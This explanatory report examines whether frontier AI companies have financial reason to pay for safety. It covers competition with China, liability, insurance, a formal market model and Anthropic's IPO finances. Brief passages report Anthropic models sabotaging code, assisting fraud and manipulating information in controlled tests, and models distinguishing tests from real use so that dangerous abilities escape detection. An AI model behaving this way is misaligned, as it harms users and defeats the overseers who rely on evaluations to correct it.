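# AI companies' incentives to pay for safety, and how competition with China affects them

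## The companies, their safety work and the two races they are in

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies largely decide for themselves how much money, staff and computing power to devote to making each system safe, and how soon to start building the next one. A few governments have begun to write safety practices into law, but most of these practices are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

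Critics suspect that profit crowds out safety, which the companies deny. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, promised in a message on the day its shares began trading that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders have trouble judging such promises because the public knows little about how the companies safeguard their most advanced systems. Many in Washington also argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. This raises three questions: whether profits crowd out safety, how much the companies spend on it, and whether China makes slowing down impossible.

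### Who the companies are and who pays for them

A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is the trained software at the core of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window and other tools. The American frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax.

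Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, and Alibaba out of online shopping and cloud computing. Anthropic has no older business to fund it. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Private investment and, increasingly, sales funded the company until 19 November 2026, when it sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion. A private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology firms raised another $26 billion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* cites the company's filing as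 showing commitments to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

Some of Anthropic's investors and suppliers are also its competitors. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of the company, and both sell their own AI. SpaceX, another competitor, rents chips to Anthropic under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported.

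OpenAI is still private. It lost $39 billion in 2025 and raises money from technology firms, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it would not rush to list its shares before it could "make confident safety decisions". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027 and had lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, after their interest fell short.

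DeepSeek long refused outside money and relied on its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. It changed course in 2026, largely to pay for computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Its investors now include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned operator China Mobile, and its second funding round valued it at about $91.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the valuation OpenAI is seeking. A state-backed fund put around $150 million directly into the first round, after at one point planning to lead it, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, reached a valuation of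 roughly $50 billion in the autumn and is preparing to list in Hong Kong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

### Making a model, and where safety work enters

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and much of that goes on compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run models. Safety research uses chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying customers.

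Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and clean it. Safety work can begin at this stage, because they can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, and even the people who trained it poorly understand its inner workings. This is a large part of why AI safety needs research and not just the careful checking that is enough for much ordinary software.

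Further training turns this raw model into something people can use. Developers show it worked examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which means letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the outputs they want. A company can use this stage to teach the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and it uses the same stage to teach the model to write better code.

Developers alternate between further training and testing. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and others measure how it behaves when it has the chance to cheat or deceive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. More thorough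 testing would help, but it takes time, and the report warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk.

Release is a company's last chance to hold a model back. The company builds the model into a product, often with filters that block harmful requests and answers, and then either sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies increasingly publish the weights. A published model is cheaper for customers and useful to researchers, but the developer cannot recall it, and outsiders can remove its safeguards more easily. A company that keeps the weights private can keep watching for misuse and updating the model after release. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at several stages so that one failure does less damage. An interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence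 in depth.

### Four kinds of safety work

Safety work means research, testing, monitoring and safeguards that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One kind makes products more reliable, because current systems sometimes invent facts, write faulty code or give misleading advice. Such mistakes are more dangerous in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, because a person has less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

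Preventing misuse is a different job because the danger comes from the user, and the system may be working as designed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the examples of designing biological weapons and attacking computer networks. Companies respond with training, filters and "trusted access" programmes, which reserve some abilities for approved users. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

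Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Grey and Segerie explain that this is difficult because a system can follow the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose, or learn goals in training that nobody meant to give it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic has said that increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in its own controlled tests. No known method rules out such behaviour, so a company that doubles its alignment budget cannot be sure how much more safety it will get.

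The remaining kind of safety work is security and monitoring inside the company. Staff must protect the model weights from theft, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. They must also monitor the AI systems the company uses internally, sometimes before release. Outsiders know less about this work than about the other kinds. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators office space, badges and company laptops so they could monitor its safety practices, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

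These kinds of work overlap. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully, for example, is alignment work that also makes a better product. Spending figures therefore depend on what a company counts as safety, and a company that includes reliability will report far more than one that counts only alignment research.

People also use "safety" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, but trustworthiness is wider. A trustworthy system is reliable, secure, fair and safe enough for people to depend on it. A system that scores loan applications may never endanger anyone's life and still be untrustworthy, if it treats one group of applicants worse than another for no good reason. Authors also define these words differently. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call a system safe if it reliably works as intended, and secure if it has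 limited potential for misuse or subversion. By their definitions, a model that readily helped a terrorist would be insecure, but as most company documents use the words today, it would be unsafe. Customers' trust is a poor guide to safety in this broader sense, because customers mostly observe reliability.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, also explain how the difference affects companies' financial incentives. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can injure the driver, who chose the car, and pedestrians, who did not. A pedestrian's injury is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. An unreliable chatbot mostly hurts its own users, who can switch to a competitor. If a model helps someone spread a disease, most of the victims will not be the company's customers. Left to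 itself, the market probably rewards reliability much better than the other three kinds of work.

### The race for customers and the race for power

The companies compete for customers, and for the investors and staff that success attracts. Customers can leave quickly. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two clients, and the company warned in its share prospectus that many large clients had no long-term contract. Anthropic launched its Opus 5.5 model in September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while Amodei was urging the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

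Such a contest could become a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might, and all end up worse off. Suppose two haulage firms bid for the same contracts. One lets its drivers skip their rest breaks and offers a lower price, so the other does the same. Each then has about as much work as before, but its drivers are more tired and more likely to crash. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that AI companies could fall into this pattern even if most of them would prefer to be careful. The argument depends on a real advantage to being first, and the paper acknowledges that there may not be one, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its errors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that safety may be somewhat profitable if the market demands it or companies fear regulation,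 but predicts that fierce competition will distort companies' calculations.

How much time a company has for testing depends largely on its lead, which is how far it is ahead of its competitors. If one phone maker sells a camera in March that its rival can only match in September, its lead is six months. Leads in AI are usually given in months too. A company with a long lead can use some of that time for testing, while one whose rival is a few weeks behind has more reason to hurry.

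States, by contrast, compete for power. Some writers believe that the first country to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how this idea took hold in the United States in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to reach human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall et al. think the race would be dangerous for everyone, and that China does not yet appear determined to join it.

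The race between companies and the race between countries are easy to confuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, covers both with one definition of "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for strategic or economic advantage. Companies also have a motive to confuse the two. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that industry leaders and policymakers increasingly invoke the race between countries to resist regulation at home. The companies' warnings about China may still be right, but those warnings need their own supporting evidence.

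The two races also need different remedies. If one law bound every American company, each could slow down without losing customers to the others. Such a law would not slow China, and American companies might lose some business to Chinese models, which already compete for their customers. The head of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said that it had nearly halved its AI spending by steering staff towards cheaper models, including two Chinese ones, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could ease the race for power, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers.

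## What a company gains and loses by paying for safety

Money that a company spends on safety can't go toward lower prices or a stronger model, but it may still be well spent. In economists' usual account, a profit-seeking company first funds the safety measures that bring it the most per dollar, then works down the list until the next dollar would return less than a dollar. If money or chips are scarce, it stops sooner because, as Askell and colleagues point out, safety work then has to return at least as much as the best alternative, such as capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI systems able to do more.

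Safety work can bring a company more sales, fewer lawsuits and fines, and a better reputation with customers and recruits. The company has to pay for staff and chips, and sometimes it has to limit a product or give it up. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a speed limit on a self-driving car, which makes the car less useful, and a facial recognition system that a company refuses to build because it could undermine civil liberties.

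Delays may be the most expensive part of safety work. Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $850 million a week. Delaying a new model by a week would lose the company only part of that, because the old model would keep selling, but even a small part would pay for many safety researchers. Disclosing risks also takes time. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* excerpts a January 2026 essay in which Amodei discusses the risk reports that Anthropic publishes with each model. They often run to hundreds of pages, and he says the company could have spent the effort on "maximal commercial advantage". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes another passage, in which he estimates that AI could make "literally trillions of dollars per year" and calls this a trap because it makes restraint so difficult.

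A safety measure can be worth its cost to society but not to the company paying for it. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it prevents $500 million of damage a year (0.005 × $100 billion). If the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, the measure saves it just $100 million a year. Society would be $300 million a year better off with the measure, but the company would be $100 million worse off, so a company that cares only about profit would turn it down.

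The company would buy the measure if it had to bear more than 40% of the damage, which liability law can bring about. It would also buy the measure if safety were worth more than $100 million a year to it in some other way, through customers, recruits or cheaper insurance. Optimists about the market expect this to happen.

Companies have motives besides profit, such as wanting to help people. Askell and colleagues think these other motives nearly always push towards more safety. They treat a company that cares only about profit as a worst case, and warn that describing companies this way can lead them to act this way.

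### Why society gains more than the company

Some of the damage that the company ignores falls on outsiders. They can sometimes sue, but AI can do harm that is too spread out for a court to trace to one company. Askell and colleagues give the example of a general loss of trust in what people read online. They also mention future generations, who cannot sue or switch to another company.

Research creates a different gap, because rivals can use the results for free. Suppose a new way of detecting deception in AI models would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. Trout (2025) suspects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory research suffers most. Companies have greatly refined the training methods they already use, but many experts think more capable systems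 will need new scientific ideas, which cost a lot up front and are hard to keep from competitors. Governments usually respond to this problem with research grants.

A company's incentive to pay for safety also falls short when an accident could cause more damage than the company can pay for. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. A company with $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident.

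Trout examined whether the leading developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all could. Many start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise more money from investors just after a disaster.

Those figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has become much richer since. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. It was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A $20 billion claim would take less than a fifth of the cash Anthropic raised in November. A $100 billion claim would take nearly all of it, and the share price would probably fall just when the company needed to raise more. Being judgment-proof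 is now mainly a problem for smaller developers and for the worst accidents.

Trout had earlier treated this as the industry's main distortion, and was surprised to conclude that it is not. Trout thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. In Trout's view, the race for customers and rivals' ability to copy research matter more.

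### Liability as a remedy

Courts can narrow the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. If the victims in the first invented example could recover enough to raise the company's share of the damage to half, the $200 million measure would save the company $250 million a year, and the company would buy it without a regulator requiring it.

American software companies have seldom faced pressure from liability lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives several reasons. Most liability law deals with harm in the physical world, and it is often hard to prove that a program caused any. Lawyers have struggled to say how much care a developer should take. Customers also sign contracts in which the developer disclaims all liability. These contracts don't bind bystanders, but a bystander who sues must still prove that the program caused harm and that the developer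 took too little care. The essay suggests that AI may end this protection, and warns that lawsuits could then stop the growth that software has driven in America for two decades.

Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. In a November 2026 essay, quoted at length in the newsletter thezvi, he argues that AI companies should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed an AI law. The newsletter's author, who criticises Amodei on much else, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the accident, so it is little use if the damage is irreversible. Askell and colleagues add that liability works only if the courts can keep up with the technology and the company can pay.

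*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of how careful companies can benefit from the law. It recommends that developers document their safety work thoroughly, which would reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure and give regulators something to check. This seems right, but a company can document its work thoroughly and still have an unsafe model. Trout notes that critics of insurance have found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, and AI companies could do the same.

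### A model of everyday accidents

Economists can say more about small, frequent accidents than about disasters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that rents out an AI model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays the fine.

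The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The provider bargains with each agency over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy works backwards from the last stage, because everyone in the game can foresee what will happen later. Each agency's cost per sale is

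c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of safety training examples the provider uses, and k is the number the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples help an agency less than its own do. The number b sets how much accidents cost when the model has had little safety training, β sets how quickly more training reduces that cost, and a is the part of the cost that no amount of training can remove.

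An agency adds examples until the next one would save less than it costs. This gives it a target for total training, K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale goes up. The agency supplies only the difference between K and what the provider's training is worth to it. If K is 100 and the provider's training is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider goes up to 80, the agency adds only 20, and its customers are no safer than before. Total safety rises only when the provider's training alone is worth more than 100.

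Competition between the agencies makes A larger. An agency with lower costs sells more, and some of its new customers come from the other agencies. The agency profits from those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch, so each agency trains its chatbot more than would be best for the industry's combined profit. With five agencies, β equal to 1 and fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give a target about 53% above the level that would maximize that combined profit. If customers' gains from cheaper travel count as well, the same five agencies train slightly too little. Each extra competitor also shrinks the sales over which an agency can spread its safety spending.

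The provider's training helps every agency at once, but the provider earns only the share of the benefit that it can win when it bargains over fees. Suppose that extra training costs $3 million and saves ten agencies $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. If the provider can capture only half of that through fees, it gets $2.5 million and does not do the training. The agencies could solve this by paying for the training jointly, but in the model each of them negotiates alone. With enough customers, however, even a small share from each adds up, and the provider may do so much training that the agencies do none.

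Tsoy then adds minimum standards. A standard for the finished chatbots has no effect if it is below K. If it is higher, the agencies have to do more safety work, and the provider does at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model never lowers total safety, though a modest one may only replace training that the agencies would have done. If a standard is too strict, the agencies may give up the model or the provider may leave the market. These results depend on Tsoy's modelling assumptions. Tsoy notes that Laufer and colleagues, who modelled one provider and one firm with a different cost formula, found that weak safety rules could reduce investment.

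Making the provider liable does not always improve safety. If the law only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and nobody's safety spending changes. New liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the whole business less profitable. Safety improves if training can prevent most of the accidents the companies would have to pay for. Otherwise, the loss of profit can outweigh the new incentive.

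Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) does not. In its model, a developer gains by following the rules only if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who do their job, is greater than the extra cost of safety. If the penalty is $10 million, half of users adopt AI and half of regulators do their job, the developer will spend up to an extra $2.5 million on safety. But in the basic version, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs money, so they stop enforcing and no penalty is large enough. Safe development can spread if governments reward regulators for catching offenders, provided AI is not too risky for users. It can also spread if users avoid AI systems when the regulator has a bad reputation, provided regulation is not too expensive.

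Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It describes accidents that become more frequent with use and predictably less frequent with more training, and the firms that use the AI bear their cost. A catastrophe might happen once or never, and most of its victims would have no dealings with either the provider or the agency. The encouraging result about competing customers is therefore weak evidence about the accident in the $100 billion example.

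### Which kinds of safety work sell

Reliability is the kind of safety that sells best. Trout observes that companies hesitate to use AI for important work, such as a bank's core activities, because it still invents facts, and that whoever solved this would gain a large advantage over competitors.

Some alignment work makes a product easier to sell. Customers want an agent that follows instructions and does not delete the wrong files, so a company has good reason to train for that. It has much less reason to find out whether the model would deceive people in a rare situation that no customer has encountered. The alignment research that matters most for preventing catastrophes is probably the hardest to sell.

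Preventing misuse mostly benefits people other than the company and its customers. Few customers will pay more for a model because it refuses to help somebody else build a weapon, and strict filters annoy some of them by blocking legitimate questions. A company still has reason to prevent misuse that could lead to a scandal or a new law, especially if the public could trace the misuse back to its model.

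A company would protect its model weights from thieves even if it had no interest in safety, because they are among its most valuable possessions. But it may not protect them well enough, because a stolen model could also do a great deal of harm to people outside the company. Monitoring its own AI systems may prevent expensive mistakes, but customers never see this work, so they can hardly reward the company for it.

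Customers also have trouble judging a model's safety because they cannot see it. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the aircraft's software. When accidents are catastrophic, waiting to find out which models cause them is a bad way to identify the safe ones.

Trout concludes that companies neglect rare and extreme risks because preventing them brings no reliable advantage over competitors. Part of the evidence is a survey in which about 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have a higher priority. When the question included work on biased AI as an example of safety research, fewer experts chose the strongest answer, "much more", though the total wanting more hardly changed. Trout takes this as a sign that the neglected risks are the catastrophic ones. The evidence is weak because the survey covered opinions about priorities, not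 actual spending, but it is consistent with companies' incentives.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues for a "race to the top", in which one company's good safety practice pushes rivals to copy it. According to Dubach, the reasoning is that a company that cares about safety has to compete with the leading companies, or those that care less will set the standard. Being among the leaders also lets it publish its practices and hire the best alignment researchers.

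When rivals use a company's safety research for free, the company has less reason to pay for it, but the public benefits from each company that uses it. A company might still pay if adopting a practice first won it something that rivals could not take away by copying, such as a good recruit.

Amodei says that this happens. In the November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. His account is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and companies pay a lot for them, but he has an interest in giving it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates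 name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

Recent events offer some support. After OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let in independent evaluators, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the idea, according to The Indian Express. But according to thezvi, the companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee would see, partly to protect their trade secrets.

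Other companies have been slower to follow. In December 2025, more than four years after Anthropic's founding, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety watchdog, gave Meta, DeepSeek and Musk's xAI some of the worst possible grades for existential safety in its index (Kulp 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). A strong race to the top would probably have influenced these companies by then, though perhaps they would have done even worse without Anthropic's example.

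thezvi raises the more basic objection that Anthropic has to build ever more powerful models to set an example from the front, which encourages its rivals to do the same. It argues that Anthropic could set much the same example from second place. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if "the top" provides enough safety, and thezvi considers it far from enough.

Business customers are a less certain source of support. A large company that asks for a "safe" model may want one that keeps its data private and does not embarrass it, which does little to prevent a catastrophe. Business customers also care about price. Coinbase, for example, moved staff to cheaper models. Tsoy's model suggests that such a move can reduce safety even in everyday use, because firms that rely on a freely published model lose the extra training a paid provider would have given it and generally do not fully replace that training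 themselves.

The rise in Anthropic's valuation does not show whether investors reward safety. Talking about the dangers of its own product has plainly not driven investors away, but the company's nine-month revenue also grew about thirteenfold in a year, which alone would have attracted them.

Insurers could reward safety more directly. Trout explains that businesses will rarely buy from an AI developer that lacks general liability and cyber insurance, which gives insurers some power over the industry. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge the careful ones less and turn the reckless ones away. But insurance can also increase risk, because people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's checks prevent more of them than moral hazard causes.

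Existing policies probably cover most of the small accidents that AI causes today, though insurers have begun to exclude some of them. But policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely therefore gets little or nothing off its premium. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the law to make the leading developers buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single insurer that they own together. That insurer would gain from safety research whichever developer used it, so it would have a reason to pay for work that no single company will fund.

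### Do companies already have reason enough?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks AI companies do not need a collective slowdown to make them careful. In September 2026 he wrote that every AI company has the responsibility and the incentive to go no faster than safety allows. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that people will not want to use agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable if their systems cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait, because this was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects market pressure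 to make companies behave responsibly.

Zuckerberg has a point about agents. An agent that handles a customer's money can do that customer far more harm than a chatbot can, so customers will probably pay more for good alignment as they hand over more of their work. Meta's delay of Muse is also evidence against the crudest version of the criticism, that no company will ever give up time for safety. But outsiders cannot tell how much Meta lost by the delay, or whether it was long enough. A company that follows its own interest will wait only until further delay stops benefiting it, which is too short a wait when the risks fall mainly on strangers.

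Many people inside the industry doubt that companies can act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among industry leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

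Meta's political spending is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument. The company has set up four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. Meta may sincerely believe that the state rules are bad, but it is spending money to keep regulation weak, and Askell and colleagues name regulation, along with markets and liability, as one of the three usual sources of pressure to make products safe.

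Amodei's critics suspect him of supporting safety rules to gain an advantage over smaller competitors. If the government requires expensive tests that Anthropic already carries out, Anthropic's costs hardly change while a small competitor's go up. The Indian Express reports that some executives and investors see the large companies' warnings as a way to get protection from competition. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports independent testing but says that protecting a company's commercial advantage "is not a 'safety goal'". Hot Air, an opinion site, claims that the evaluators and auditors in Amodei's plan would come from organisations with ties to Anthropic and its investors.

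Governments have good reason to choose the auditors themselves, whatever Amodei's motives are. But the plan would also let governments stop Anthropic from training or releasing its own models, which is a lot to give up for an advantage over smaller competitors.

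## How financing and company control bear on safety

A company's payment commitments partly determine how long it can afford to hold back a model, and whether it does so depends on who controls the company. Anthropic had to disclose its payment commitments and who controls it in its share prospectus, the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public. It filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and an updated one a week later.

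### From money raised to new models

AI companies must order compute long before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Amodei said in December 2025 that a company that orders too little can't serve its customers and one that orders too much may go bankrupt, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*.

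So far the bets have paid off. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), a blog post hostile to the company, reports 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. In the first half of 2026 revenue reached $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the shares it owed the noteholders rose in value with the company. The operating result, which excludes this charge, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared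 gains since* (2026).

Most of Anthropic's spending on new compute is still to come. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would have to grow by about half to cover those deals, not counting staff pay. Many of the compute costs are fixed, while revenue depends mostly on how much customers use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that if it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and be more likely to default on its debts.

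Anthropic relies on new models for that growth. It told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, but grew by only 47% in the third. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on Anthropic's models, which customers liked less than OpenAI's at the time, though some people attribute part of it to the season.

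The newsletter also says that the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build more capable AI that then does the same. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is right, a pause in development would lose the company a few weeks of sales and also make its models fall behind in helping to build their successors.

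Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds between safety, compute and expensive staff, Wang and Soni report. It also says the returns on safety spending are unclear, and it does not disclose how much it spends. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at some cost to shareholders in the near term.

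Anthropic also warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents, new regulation and a damaged reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton business school professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

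These warnings are only moderate evidence of what Anthropic expects. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something, and Anthropic lists 88. Anthropic also predicts in the prospectus that the market will reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. The warnings and the prediction could both be true, since the market mainly rewards reliability.

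Financing has not yet done much to limit how careful Anthropic can be. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and, as thezvi points out, still held nearly all of that money. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September, and share sales in November added about $105 billion. Its compute commitments for the following 12 months came to $69.8 billion, less than a third of the two combined. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model by weeks or even months, but not to grow slowly for several years, because its largest bills come later. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money and may have less room to be careful.

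### Why estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ

Between September and November 2026, news organisations put Anthropic's compute commitments at anything from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. The lowest figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists what the company expected to spend with each of six partners over about a decade:

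| Partner | Expected spending | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Largely not, unless one side defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
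| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals add up to about $414 billion, which explains why Anthropic said about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The xAI deal is large, but Anthropic could drop it more easily than the others if it decided to slow down.

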